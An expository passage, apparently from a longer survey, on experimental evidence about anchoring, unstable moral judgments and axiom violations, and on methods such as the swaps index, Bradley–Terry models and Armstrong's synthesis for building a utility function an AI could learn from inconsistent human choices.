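*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of anchors and prices. The overall effect was moderate and smaller than early studies had suggested. Using real money made no clear difference to it. Anchors had more influence when they weren't obviously random, which suggests that people sometimes treat the number as a hint about what the product is worth. That might be sensible, so not all of the effect is evidence that people's preferences are arbitrary. But it can't explain why social security digits also influence what people will pay.

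### Constructed or discovered

Slovic and many other psychologists conclude that people often have no ready preference to report and form one while answering. These constructed preferences depend partly on how the question is asked. Plott, who had tried and failed to eliminate preference reversals in 1979, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, according to which people do have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to care before they can act on them reliably. If this is right, an AI could find a person's utility function by giving her enough experience with the options.

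People's answers can become more consistent with practice whether they are discovering their preferences or constructing them, so consistency alone can't show which is happening. If they are discovering them, the effect of an initial anchor should fade, and the prices they put on options should come to rank those options the same way their choices do. If they are constructing them, people who start from different figures may each settle into a consistent pattern around their own starting figure.

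Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, give the discovery view some support. They had people value bets in repeated markets with incentives and feedback, and Collins and James (2015) note that this made reversals less common. Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants also chose more consistently among lotteries as they practiced, without any feedback. Fudenberg and colleagues mention that most people have plenty of experience with risky choices about money, which is another reason to expect stability in such cases.

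But bidders in a market also see what others bid. According to Ariely and colleagues, participants in Cox and Grether's auctions adjusted their bids in response to the market price. Their bids may therefore have become more consistent partly because they copied one another.

Ariely and colleagues tested how a market affects anchoring by auctioning the unpleasant noise. Students in groups of six to eight stated the payment they wanted, and the three lowest bidders listened to the noise for the fourth-lowest bid. Everyone in a group had started with the same anchor, either 10 cents or $1. Over nine rounds, bids within each group moved closer together, but bids in the high-anchor groups stayed far above those in the low-anchor groups. Listeners earned an average of 59 cents per noise in the high-anchor groups and 8 cents in the low-anchor groups. The agreement within a single group could therefore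 be mistaken for evidence of a true price.

The construction view predicts this result, but it comes from only 53 students, and the later replication found a weaker anchoring effect for the same kind of noise. Nine short rounds may also be too little experience. The evidence so far suggests that each view is right about some options. People seem to have fairly settled attitudes to simple lotteries and familiar goods, at least after practice, and to improvise when they have to price something they have never bought or sold.

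An AI that asks its principal many similar questions has the same problem as the economist. In another of the noise experiments, people were given three anchor prices in a row, each with a different sound. Those who began with 90 cents and ended with 10 still asked for 63 cents for the last sound, while those given the same anchors in the opposite order asked for 45. If the AI's first question influences the principal's later answers in this way, those answers will look consistent even though a different first question would have changed them. To check for this, the AI would have to vary its first question, perhaps on separate occasions.

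### The same moral question on ten days

Some researchers want AI systems to make moral decisions, such as how to allocate scarce medical care, by learning from people's judgments. Most of the surveys they use ask each question only once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) questioned the same people in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each question described two patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 questions per session, six of which recurred in every session. The researchers varied the order of the patients and their features in these six so that people would be less likely to notice the repetition.

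In the larger of two studies, with 52 participants, three of the recurring questions had an obvious answer and three divided people. One of the divisive ones compared

- an underweight patient who would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had one elderly dependent, with
- an obese patient who would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no elderly dependents.

The second patient would also be able to work more hours after the transplant.

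People gave their own most common answer more than 99% of the time on the obvious questions and 86% to 88% of the time on the divisive ones. Someone who answered at random would still score at least 50%, so these percentages overstate how consistent people are. A person who gives her usual answer 86% of the time will give different answers on 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24% of pairs of days. Individual scores on the divisive questions ranged from 50% to 100%, and only five people never changed an answer to any of the six.

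Carelessness doesn't seem to be the cause. People took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones, and when the program asked them to confirm a choice, they changed it less than 2% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and added up the weights to score the patients. People's answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer.

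They also trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session. Two models of the same person agreed on only about 80% to 83% of all possible pairs of patients. Much of the disagreement arises because 60 answers are too few to determine a model precisely. When the researchers simulated people who always followed one fixed rule, the models agreed only 89% of the time. The remaining gap of seven to nine percentage points probably reflects real changes in how people answered.

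Boerstler and colleagues cite a similar result for other moral dilemmas. In a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 8% to 20% of participants changed their minds about whether someone should sacrifice some people to save others.

People may sometimes change their answers because the question leaves out something their preference depends on. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analyzed 1,500 people's written instructions for how an AI should behave. People often wanted one thing by default and another on request. A rater who wants a chatbot to be formal unless the user asks for jokes could pick the formal answer one day and the funny one the next, depending on whether she imagines a user who asked for jokes. Her preference would be stable, but her answers would look like noise in a comparison that leaves out the user's request.

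### Stable rankings and arbitrary amounts

People's preferences are most likely to hold across questions and days when the options differ clearly on something they care about. Examples include preferring a better wine to a worse one, preferring a short noise to a long one, and giving a kidney to the patient who has waited longer and is otherwise no worse off. An AI can reasonably try to match these preferences over a few weeks, but none of these experiments followed people for years.

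Answers to close calls are less stable, though an error there may matter little by the principal's own standards. It can still matter a great deal to one of the patients. An AI should at least ask such questions more than once before treating an answer as settled.

Amounts are the least stable, and this may do harm even though a utility function's unit is arbitrary. In Ariely and colleagues' experiment, students with the highest digits offered $38 for the rare wine and $28 for the ordinary one, while those with the lowest offered $12 and $9. Both groups offered about a third more for the rare wine, so the anchors changed prices a little like a change of unit would.

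But the value of money didn't change along with the value of the wine. If the ordinary bottle costs $5 and the rare one $10, an AI that relied on the first set of prices would buy the rare wine, because it is worth $10 more to the student and costs only $5 more. With the second set, the rare wine is still worth more, but only by $3, so the AI would buy the ordinary one.

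## Deciding whether a violation is a mistake or part of what the person wants

Leonard Savage violated his own theory at least twice. He gave inconsistent answers to Allais's problems, then thought again and reversed one of his preferences. "I have corrected an error," he wrote, in a passage that Nielsen and Rehbeck quote in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). His bets on Ellsberg's urns also violated the theory, but he never took them back.

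An AI that saw only Savage's first answers couldn't have told whether they reflected a mistake or a preference. If it guessed wrong, it would either repeat his mistake on his behalf, perhaps when investing his savings, or overrule what he wanted. Philosophers have used argument to try to settle which violations are mistakes, while economists have asked the people who commit them.

### Money pumps

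Cyclic preferences can cost a person money for nothing. Suppose Maurice has a ticket to Rome and would pay $1 to act on each of his preferences. He pays $1 to stay at home instead, $1 more to swap home for the mountains, and a third dollar to swap the mountains for Rome. He now has the ticket he started with and is $3 poorer.

Maurice can avoid this if he knows what offers are coming and they stop once he refuses one. He knows that if he accepts the second offer, the mountains, he will then pay for Rome and end up $3 poorer. He would rather be at home and $1 poorer, so he refuses the second offer and has paid only once, for something he wanted.

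The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz designed a pump that works even on someone with foresight. Suppose that on Monday Maurice can pay $1 to settle on staying at home, or wait. On Tuesday he can settle on Rome, or wait again. On Wednesday he can have either the mountains or home, at no cost. He reasons backward:

1. On Wednesday he would choose the mountains over home.
2. Waiting on Tuesday therefore leads to the mountains, so he would take Rome.
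3. Waiting on Monday therefore leads to Rome, and he prefers home even if it costs $1.

So he pays on Monday for something he could have had free on Wednesday.

The argument assumes that Maurice decides each day by looking only at what he can still get. If he could resolve on Monday to wait twice and then stay at home, and keep to that plan on Wednesday, he would lose nothing. Gustafsson defends the assumption on the grounds that options a person can no longer reach shouldn't affect what it is rational for her to choose now.

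The argument needs two more assumptions to count against incomplete preferences. The woman who swapped teaching with a raise for carpentry, and then carpentry for teaching without the raise, also ended up worse off. But Maurice preferred each swap he made, while she had no preference for either of hers and could have declined. To call her irrational, one has to assume that being permitted to make both swaps is enough to make her so, and that the second swap is permissible whatever she gave up earlier.

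The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the second claim. The person choosing between teaching and carpentry can use the same safeguard as her AI and refuse anything worse than what she has given up. Her choices then depend on her past, because someone who had never been offered the raise could choose either job. But she avoids the loss without having to form a preference between the two jobs.

A similar money pump works on people who violate independence. Suppose a woman makes the usual choices in the common ratio problem. She prefers a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. She has a ticket that gives her a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where she gets $3,000. She pays $1 to replace the $3,000 with an 80% chance of $4,000, which gives her a 20% chance of $4,000 overall. If she reaches the second stage, she pays another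 $1 to change it back, so she has spent $2 to get the $3,000 she would have received anyway. If she doesn't reach it, she has lost $1.

The economist Mark Machina answered that she needn't forget the risk she has already taken. If she still thinks of the second stage as part of the whole gamble, she will keep the 80% chance and pay only once, so this pump too works only if the past doesn't matter to her choice.

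### Cycles that seem reasonable

Some philosophers think a cycle can be reasonable. In 1990 Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighboring settings, so each week he prefers to go up. By the end he is in such pain that he would return all the money to go back to 0. Quinn thought the man should choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it.

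Larry Temkin explains such cycles by arguing that different things matter in different comparisons. If two pains are almost equally intense, the one that lasts much longer is worse. We can therefore go from two years of torture to a very long mild headache in a series of steps, each to a pain that is slightly milder but much longer, and so worse. Yet when we compare the torture with the headache directly, duration hardly matters, and the torture is worse.

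The main reply is that at least one step does more harm than it seems to. Quinn's man receives $10 million in total. If the pain at the top setting outweighs that, and the harm of the steps adds up, then the average step does more than $10,000 worth of harm, whether or not he can feel it. He might notice the harm by comparing each of two neighboring settings with setting 0. Temkin would deny that harms always add up in this way, so the reply assumes part of what is in dispute.

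An AI that asked the man each week what he preferred, and turned the dial accordingly, would take him to 1,000. It would serve him better by asking once, at the start, where he wants to stop.

### Letting people choose their own rules

Nielsen and Rehbeck asked 110 people, mostly students, about six axioms, presented as rules and illustrated with colored circles. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose a lottery for them or to make the choice themselves. They then made 33 choices, many taken from experiments in which people had violated the axioms. Finally, they saw each case in which they had violated a rule they had selected. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict alone. Any of these decisions could determine their pay.

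| Rule | Wanted it | Violations shown | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: choose the same way if the same choice comes up again | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Smaller sets: the best of three is still the best of two | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence: changing a part that two lotteries share doesn't matter | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
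| Independence | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance: take the lottery with better chances of exceeding any amount | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

Overall, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases and dropped the rule in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck count the 47% as mistaken choices by the person's own standards. Wanting a rule didn't help people follow it. They violated the rules they wanted 30% of the time and the others 24%.

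People may accept a rule just because an experimenter offers it. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A". Only about one person in ten wanted to follow a typical opposite. But for independence, people's responses to violations are less reassuring. In an online experiment with 500 people, those who wanted independence changed their choices to fit it in 31% of violations, and those who wanted its opposite changed theirs to fit the opposite just as often.

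People who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking were twice as likely to change their choices to fit the independence axiom as to drop the axiom. Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. Some of the people who changed their choices may therefore have been deferring to a rule rather than recognizing a mistake.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the laboratory data one axiom at a time. Transitivity and the rule about smaller sets were the only axioms for which they found clear evidence that people correct their choices more often to fit the axiom than to fit its opposite. They then tested the rule about smaller sets on 451 new participants. Those who wanted to follow the rule corrected 21% of their violations, while those who wanted to follow its opposite corrected 7%.

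Bayle and colleagues conclude that violations of independence are better understood as a rejection of the axiom. Their evidence doesn't establish this, since people dropped independence after only 16% of violations and changed nothing after nearly half. Bayle and colleagues also suggest that people may struggle to see how rules about mixed lotteries apply to their own choices, which fits those figures better. The result for consistency is weak evidence either way, because only 5% of participants wanted its opposite.

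### How presenting an axiom as a rule can make it attractive

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that the 2022 experiment made the axioms look too good. It presented them alongside absurd rules, which made them look better by comparison. Calling an axiom a "decision rule" may also have suggested that it was correct. The experiment then told people that their choices were inconsistent with the axiom, but gave them no reason to depart from it.

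In their own experiment, 237 students in Bonn saw only sensible axioms, which the researchers called "choice assistants". Students reviewed all their choices related to an axiom together, including those that already agreed with it. The researchers also picked lotteries that gave people a reason to violate the axioms, such as these two:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
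| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30, but the first offers a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so dominance favors the first. Yet if the last column comes up, someone who took the first lottery gets nothing and knows she could have had €30. She might take the second to avoid that regret.

Under these conditions, 83% of students wanted dominance, 68% wanted transitivity and only 40% wanted branch independence. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the student ended up both wanting the axiom and obeying it, and intentional if she ended up neither wanting nor obeying it. About 70% of the violations that fit either definition were intentional. The intentional share was 45% for dominance, 73% for transitivity and 91% for branch independence.

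These shares depend heavily on who is included. They fall to 13%, 43% and 63% among students who had wanted the axiom at the start, the only students whose violations Nielsen and Rehbeck examined. A student who turned down the assistant, violated the axiom and then changed nothing counts as an intentional violator. She may have rejected the axiom, but she may also have preferred to make her own choices, or been too tired to revise them. Herweg and colleagues changed much else along with the wording, so we can't tell from their results how much the word "rule" matters by itself.

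When displays showed which prizes occurred together, 52% of students violated dominance at least once. When 112 other students saw the same lotteries as plain lists of prizes and chances, none did. The lists made the better lottery obvious, but they also removed the comparison that causes regret, so the difference doesn't show whether the first group was confused or avoiding regret.

### Giving people arguments

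In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people arguments about the sure-thing principle, Savage's version of independence. Most people who had violated the principle kept violating it. The choices were hypothetical and the group was small, but Bayle and colleagues note that larger recent experiments had similar results.

One of these experiments, published in 2024, tested 147 participants with real money at stake. The 60 who had violated the principle in an Allais problem read an argument for it, and 32 of them changed their choices to obey it. The 87 who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for violating it, and 33 of them changed their choices to violate it. The share of participants who violated the principle stayed at 41%, but 50 of the 61 who violated it after reading the arguments did so in the way Allais had defended. Most of those who had first violated it in the opposite way,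 which has no well-known defense, stopped violating it that way.

An AI that explained only Savage's argument to its principal might well persuade her to satisfy independence, and one that explained only Allais's might persuade her to violate it. Either AI could then report that she had made up her own mind. An AI would have to give her both arguments before treating her revised choice as evidence of what she wants.

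### Showing people their own conflicting answers

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked people to choose between imaginary retirement investments rather than judge abstract rules. They described the investments in several ways that should make no difference under expected utility. When a person's answers conflicted, they showed her both and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. They also broke the independence axiom into simpler conditions, each linking just two descriptions.

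Among 237 Cornell students who went through this twice, a few weeks apart, conflicts between descriptions fell from 22% of those possible to 8%. Cycles fell from 38% to 5%. When the researchers asked about answers that already agreed, students changed them only 2% of the time, so they weren't revising merely because someone had asked. They may still have inferred from the questions that conflicting answers were wrong.

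The students were much more willing to correct themselves than those who saw independence as a single rule. This supports the idea that people often leave violations uncorrected because they don't understand them. But the choices were hypothetical, so the students lost nothing by being agreeable.

Even when people willingly change an answer, they aren't always correcting a mistake. Students who were asked why they had changed an answer said 46% of the time that they had made a mistake at first, and 38% of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. In the second case, the questions may have created the preference that an AI would then match.

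One kind of conflict didn't become rarer. In about 14% of possible cases, both at the start and at the end, students chose differently between two investments depending on whether they had first given up a safe one. Their choices didn't shift consistently toward more or less risk, so it is hard to say what they were responding to. But money pumps depend on the assumption that what a person turned down earlier shouldn't matter, and these students kept violating a very similar condition after seeing the conflict.

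### Whether complexity causes the violations

If people violate axioms because lotteries are hard to evaluate, they should make the same errors in equally complicated tasks that involve no risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this by asking participants to value lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and riskless "mirrors" of them, such as 10% of $25 for certain, which is $2.50. The usual anomalies appeared in both, often equally strongly. People valued even the mirrors as if they were distorting probabilities and fearing losses. Those who showed an anomaly with the mirrors also tended to show it with lotteries.

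A person's attitude to risk can't explain why she values a guaranteed $2.50 at some other amount. If the same errors affect how people value lotteries, the weighting function in rank-dependent utility partly describes bad arithmetic, and an AI that copied it would copy those mistakes.

In a 2025 comment with the same title, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues argued that the experiment had confused its participants. They found that the similarity between lotteries and mirrors came from the 75% who made errors on the comprehension questions. Those participants also violated dominance five to ten times as often as people in earlier studies.

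Oprea replied that some of the criticisms addressed claims he hadn't made, and that he had argued that complexity influences how people value lotteries. In a shorter response, *Reply to Data Colada*, he added that it was "not quite right" to say he rejected prospect theory, since the theory describes behavior and people have long disagreed about what explains that behavior. He also objected that the critics' results relied on medians, which a small change in the data could overturn. Uri Simonsohn, one of the critics, defended the medians in *"Complexity" 2* (2025).

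Despite the dispute, Oprea's broader point still holds in a weaker form. Confused people can make choices that look like a distinctive attitude to risk. But this experiment's instructions may have caused the confusion, and if so, confusion wouldn't explain the same patterns among people who understood their choices.

### Which violations an AI should correct

The case for correcting violations is strongest for dominance and the rule about smaller sets. Most people want to follow both, and violations of dominance disappeared when the lotteries were easy to read. An AI can take the better lottery unless its principal says she minds the regret. Before correcting a violation of the smaller-set rule, it should check whether the person has a good reason for it, as Sen's dinner guest did for leaving the last apple.

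When a principal's preferences form a cycle, the AI should show her the whole cycle and ask her to rank the options. Students in a study by Benjamin and colleagues ranked the options in 73% of the cycles they saw. When they refused, their most common reason, at 46%, was that they didn't know what they preferred. They seldom said the options were equally good. Some apparent cycles may therefore include options the person doesn't know how to compare, and an AI that forced a ranking would be inventing preferences.

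Independence is different because many people keep violating it even after they notice they are doing so, and arguments persuade some people to follow it and others to violate it. An AI has no good reason to correct such a violation unless its principal changes her choice after hearing both sides. The same caution applies to ambiguity aversion, as Savage's case suggests.

None of these experiments tested whether people want complete preferences. The money-pump argument against incomplete preferences also needs the most extra assumptions, and the woman can avoid being pumped without comparing the two careers. Having no preference between teaching and carpentry is not a mistake for her AI to correct.

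## Building one utility function from inconsistent choices

After an AI has shown its principal her mistakes, some of her choices will probably still conflict. If the AI has to match a single utility function, someone must construct one, called a reconstructed utility, that fits those choices as well as possible.

Suppose an AI orders lunch for a woman who likes three dishes, A, B and C. She has chosen between each pair ten times:

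- Between A and B, she took A 8 times and B 2 times.
- Between B and C, she took B 7 times and C 3 times.
- Between A and C, she took C 6 times and A 4 times.

Her majority choices form a cycle, though the last majority is slim. Someone who chose between A and C by tossing a coin would have about a 38% chance of taking C at least six times in ten. The cycle may therefore be noise, but the AI still has to order something.

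### Counting contradictions

One procedure tries every possible ranking and keeps the one that the fewest choices contradict. Three dishes have six rankings without ties:

| Ranking | A–B choices against it | B–C choices against it | A–C choices against it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 7 | 4 | 13 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 7 | 6 | 15 |
| B, C, A | 8 | 3 | 4 | 15 |
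| B, A, C | 8 | 3 | 6 | 17 |
| C, B, A | 8 | 7 | 4 | 19 |

The winning ranking is A, B, C, which contradicts 11 of the 30 choices. This gives her only an ordinal utility function, so the AI learns nothing about how she would rank lotteries. The result is also fragile, because if she had taken C over A once more, the top two rankings would have tied, with each contradicting 12 choices.

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, look for the preference relation closest to a person's choices "in terms of welfare loss". Their swaps index counts how many of the available options rank above the one she took. When she chooses between two options, this is the count in the table. When all three dishes are on the menu, the ranking A, B, C gets one swap if she takes B and two if she takes C. An older method by Houtman and Maks, which the paper also discusses, finds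 the largest set of choices that fits some ranking. It treats taking B and taking C as equally bad, because neither fits the ranking A, B, C.

The procedure works if she takes the better option more than half the time in every pair. With enough data, most of her choices in each pair will then agree with her true ranking. Any other ranking reverses at least one pair and will contradict most of her choices in that pair. Lu and Netzer extended the swaps index to shoppers choosing among infinitely many bundles of goods. They found that the index still recovers the true preference under a similar condition, which some models of imperfect choice satisfy and others violate.

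A majority cycle that persists as the data grow would show that the assumption is false. If she took C over A in 60 of 100 choices, luck would be a poor explanation. The procedure could still return the ranking A, B, C, but only by treating most of her choices between A and C as mistakes. A steady bias is worse because the choices don't reveal it. If a smoker who wants to quit smokes nine times in ten, the best-fitting ranking puts smoking first, and only one choice in ten contradicts it.

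### Fitting a noisy chooser

Reward learning usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score r and assumes that

P(she takes x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))).

This is the earlier noise model applied to two options, with β absorbed into the scores. She has a 50% chance of choosing either option when their scores are equal, and her choice becomes more predictable as the gap between the scores grows.

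Fitting the model means finding the scores that make her actual choices most probable. At those scores, the predicted number of times she chooses each dish equals the actual number. A was chosen 8 + 4 = 12 times, B 2 + 7 = 9 times and C 3 + 6 = 9 times. B and C were each offered 20 times and chosen equally often, so they get the same score, which we can set to 0. A was chosen 12 of the 20 times it was offered, so the model must give it a 60% chance against either B or C. Its score is therefore ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

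| Choice | Times she made it | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| B over C | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| A over C | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

So the model puts A first and ties B with C, although she took B over C seven times in ten.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out when such scores can fit exactly. Each option must have a positive number such that the odds in every pair equal the ratio of the two numbers. Those numbers cancel when we multiply the odds around a loop, so the product must be 1. Here it is 8/2 × 7/3 × 6/4 = 14. If the model were correct, a misfit this large would occur about one time in forty.

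People without cycles can fail this check too. Someone who chooses A over B, B over C and A over C, each 90% of the time, has a clear ranking, but her product is 9 × 9 × 1/9 = 9. Besides a ranking, the model requires her odds of choosing A over C to equal the product of the other two odds, which is 81 to 1.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no scores fit exactly, fitting finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to her choice rates. Pairs that appear more often in the data get more weight. Suppose the AI had asked about A and C 100 times instead of 10, and she had chosen C 60 times. Every choice rate is the same as before, but C now comes first, about 0.29 above A, and B comes last. The ranking with the fewest contradictions also becomes C, A, B, which 49 choices contradict, compared with 65 for A, B, C. So whoever decides how often to ask each question can determine which dish comes out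 as her favorite. If the model were correct, the extra questions would only make the estimates more precise.

Unlike a ranking, the scores are cardinal. In the original data, a coin toss between A and B has an average score of about 0.2, so an AI that treats the scores as utilities will prefer the toss to C, even though she has never chosen between lotteries. The inference depends on the assumptions that people choose more consistently when they care more and that the noise in their choices is the same for every pair. If she is tired and makes more errors, the gaps between the scores will shrink even though she likes the dishes as much as before.

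The model also works poorly when choices are perfectly consistent. If she never takes dish D from the menu, lowering D's score always improves the fit, so no finite score is best. The software stops at some finite score, but that score doesn't measure how much she dislikes D.

Mixing different situations can hide preferences. Jim's advisor always picks the nearest of three meeting places, but her overall choice rates give all three the same score. An AI would then have no reason to choose one over another, although she has a clear favorite every day. Scores that depend on the room she has just left would solve this, but the AI has to know which context matters.

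### Keeping only what no choice contradicts

Both procedures so far override some of her choices. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a relation that overrides none of them. It ranks x above y only if she never chooses y when x is available. In the lunch data, she chose each dish over each of the others at least twice, so the relation doesn't rank any of them above another. It would rank A, B and C above the dish D, which she never chooses. An AI that followed the relation would avoid D but have no guidance for choosing among A, B and C.

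The relation can remove a cycle if the data include choices from larger sets. If Maurice chose only between pairs, the relation would reproduce his cycle. But when he has all three options, he must choose one. If he chooses to stay at home, the relation no longer ranks the mountains above home, because he chose home when the mountains were available. It still ranks home above Rome and Rome above the mountains. This is why Bernheim and Rangel can show that, under weak assumptions, the relation has no cycles.

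Their method needs only choice data and no model of error, so it counts every slip as evidence. Suppose she prefers A to D but takes D by accident 5% of the time. After ten choices between them, there is a 60% chance that the relation still ranks A above D. After 50, the chance is 8%. Unlike in the other two procedures, collecting more data leaves the AI with less to match. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* defends the approach by arguing that useful theories of behavior generally assume considerable underlying coherence. A nearly empty ranking shows that this coherence is missing. Like the other procedures, the method does not detect a mistake that she makes every time.

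Bernheim and Rangel accept that the relation sometimes ranks few of the options, and they allow it to be refined, for example by discarding choices that rest on a false belief. If she took B over A only on the two days when the menu swapped their names, dropping those choices leaves A ranked above B. But this requires deciding which choices are mistakes, and the result may still be only a partial ranking, which no single utility function can represent.

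### Combining partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed starting from a person's thoughts instead of her choices. He set out the idea in a 2019 research agenda and explained it in an interview, Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). The procedure has roughly five steps:

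1. Find the person's partial preferences. Each compares situations that differ in one respect and ignores almost everything else, such as seeing a film with a friend or alone. The AI also estimates how strongly she holds each one.
2. Group similar partial preferences and extend them to situations she hasn't considered.
3. Put them on a common scale and combine them. By default, preferences about the world add up. Preferences about what kind of person she is combine in a way that avoids sacrificing any of them.
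4. Adjust the weights using her meta-preferences, which are preferences about her own preferences. Some of these can also change the default rules. Each one affects only preferences below it, which prevents loops.
5. Check that the resulting utility function doesn't recommend anything disastrous.

Suppose she prefers A to C for its taste, with a weight of 3, and C to A for her health, with a weight of 2. A comes out ahead by 1. If she also wishes she cared more about her health, and this meta-preference raises the health weight to 4, C comes out ahead by 1. A strong enough preference for A's taste would still outweigh her health preference, because a meta-preference doesn't automatically override the preferences it applies to.

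The AI can't get these weights from her 30 choices. It would have to ask her short hypothetical questions that disturb her thinking as little as possible, or perhaps learn to read her mental models from her brain. Armstrong regards this as the most important part of the project. The project depends on the assumption that a person's preferences are in those models, even when she says or does something else. He makes this assumption because choices alone can't reveal both what someone wants and how rational she is.

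Armstrong has two main reasons for ending with a utility function. The first is stability, since if someone's preferences form a cycle, what they end up with depends on the order of the offers. He expects people to move toward utility functions anyway as they learn to control their preferences, because inconsistency makes them lose things they value. The second reason is that designers can transfer a utility function from one agent or situation to another more easily than other kinds of goal.

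The argument from losses is weaker than it looks, because a person with incomplete preferences can avoid those losses by remembering what she has given up. Stability is a better reason, but it concerns what an AI can safely pursue, not what the person is like. Armstrong also says that a utility function can represent almost any preferences, even ones that depend on the order of events. But then, as with complete histories, requiring a utility function rules out almost nothing.

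Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* works through an imaginary case in which a robot sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt into bins. The robot had no preference between having an egg on the belt and having it elsewhere, but the procedure required a number, so it gave the two groups of situations the same average value. As a result, an egg had a positive value at some points on the belt, which Armstrong found odd. The robot happened to have a meta-preference that only the bins should matter, and this removed the odd values. A person without such a meta-preference would be left with them, because the default rules assign relative values even to things she can't compare.

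Armstrong argued that because there is no single correct way to combine the pieces, small changes to the rules shouldn't lead to disaster, and that if they do, the whole approach is wrong. This is a reasonable test of safety, but many different utility functions could pass it. He described the result as something the procedure constructs, not discovers. An AI that matched this function would therefore be matching the procedure's rules as well as the person.

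By 2022 Armstrong had co-founded a company, Aligned AI, and was working on how to extend concepts and values to unfamiliar situations. In one test, an AI learned from images of smiling people captioned "happy" and unsmiling people captioned "sad". When faces and captions no longer matched, it had to propose both possible meanings of its goal. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he still referred to the 2019 agenda, but said that our values are "clearly not pieces of a single, well-defined full human utility function". The newer work takes up the second step of the procedure but doesn't supply the measurements of mental models that the first step needs.

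### What developers use now

Bradley–Terry is the only one of the four procedures routinely used to train AI. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default objective for learning rewards from pairwise comparisons. It is easy to fit, always gives a result, and can score answers that nobody has compared. The swaps index and Bernheim and Rangel's relation come from welfare economics. Economists still test choices against rankings, as Dohmen and Gerasimou did in 2025.

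Developers can use Bradley–Terry scores without believing that people have them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process" and says it does not treat human values as literally a single number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

Recent variants of the Bradley–Terry model address some of its limits. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each answer a range of possible scores with probabilities, and derives Bradley–Terry as a special case. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) combines the single score with separate scores for several qualities. A comparison also records which answer won but not why, so a reward model may learn to reward superficial features. *Reward Modeling from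 Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) therefore adds people's written comments, which include some of the reasons that Armstrong wanted.

The scores don't have to be one person's utility function. Training data often pool comparisons from many raters, and some comparisons come from other AI systems. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers in practice try to improve a model's performance on particular skills and don't measure how well it matches particular values. Scores can be good enough for that purpose even if they don't accurately describe any rater's preferences.

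## Why different methods recover different utility functions

Suppose a woman is indifferent between $40 for certain and a 50% chance of $100. An AI assumes that her utility for x dollars is u(x) = (x/100)^a and tries to find a. If she maximizes expected utility, then 0.4^a = 0.5, so a is about 0.76. But she may weight probabilities, as in rank-dependent utility. Under the standard weighting formula in *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025), people treat a 50% chance as about 42%. Then 0.4^a = 0.42, so a is about 0.95.

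The AI now has to choose for her between the gamble and $45 for certain. Her one answer fits both functions, but they can lead to different choices. The first function gives $45 a utility of 0.55, which is more than the gamble's 0.5, so the AI takes the $45. The second function gives $45 only 0.47. If the AI regards her weighting as a mistake, it uses the second function with the true probability and takes the gamble.

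The AI can find out whether she weights probabilities by asking her about more gambles. She should value a 10% chance of $100 at about $5 if she maximizes expected utility, but at about $17 if she weights probabilities by the formula. Her choices can't show whether the weighting is a mistake, though. If it is part of what she wants, the gamble is worth only 0.42 to her and the AI should take the $45. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) builds such weights into the model a robot uses to learn rewards from people's comparisons. Someone still has to decide whether the robot should apply the weights when it acts for those people.

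### Splitting behavior into a planner and a reward

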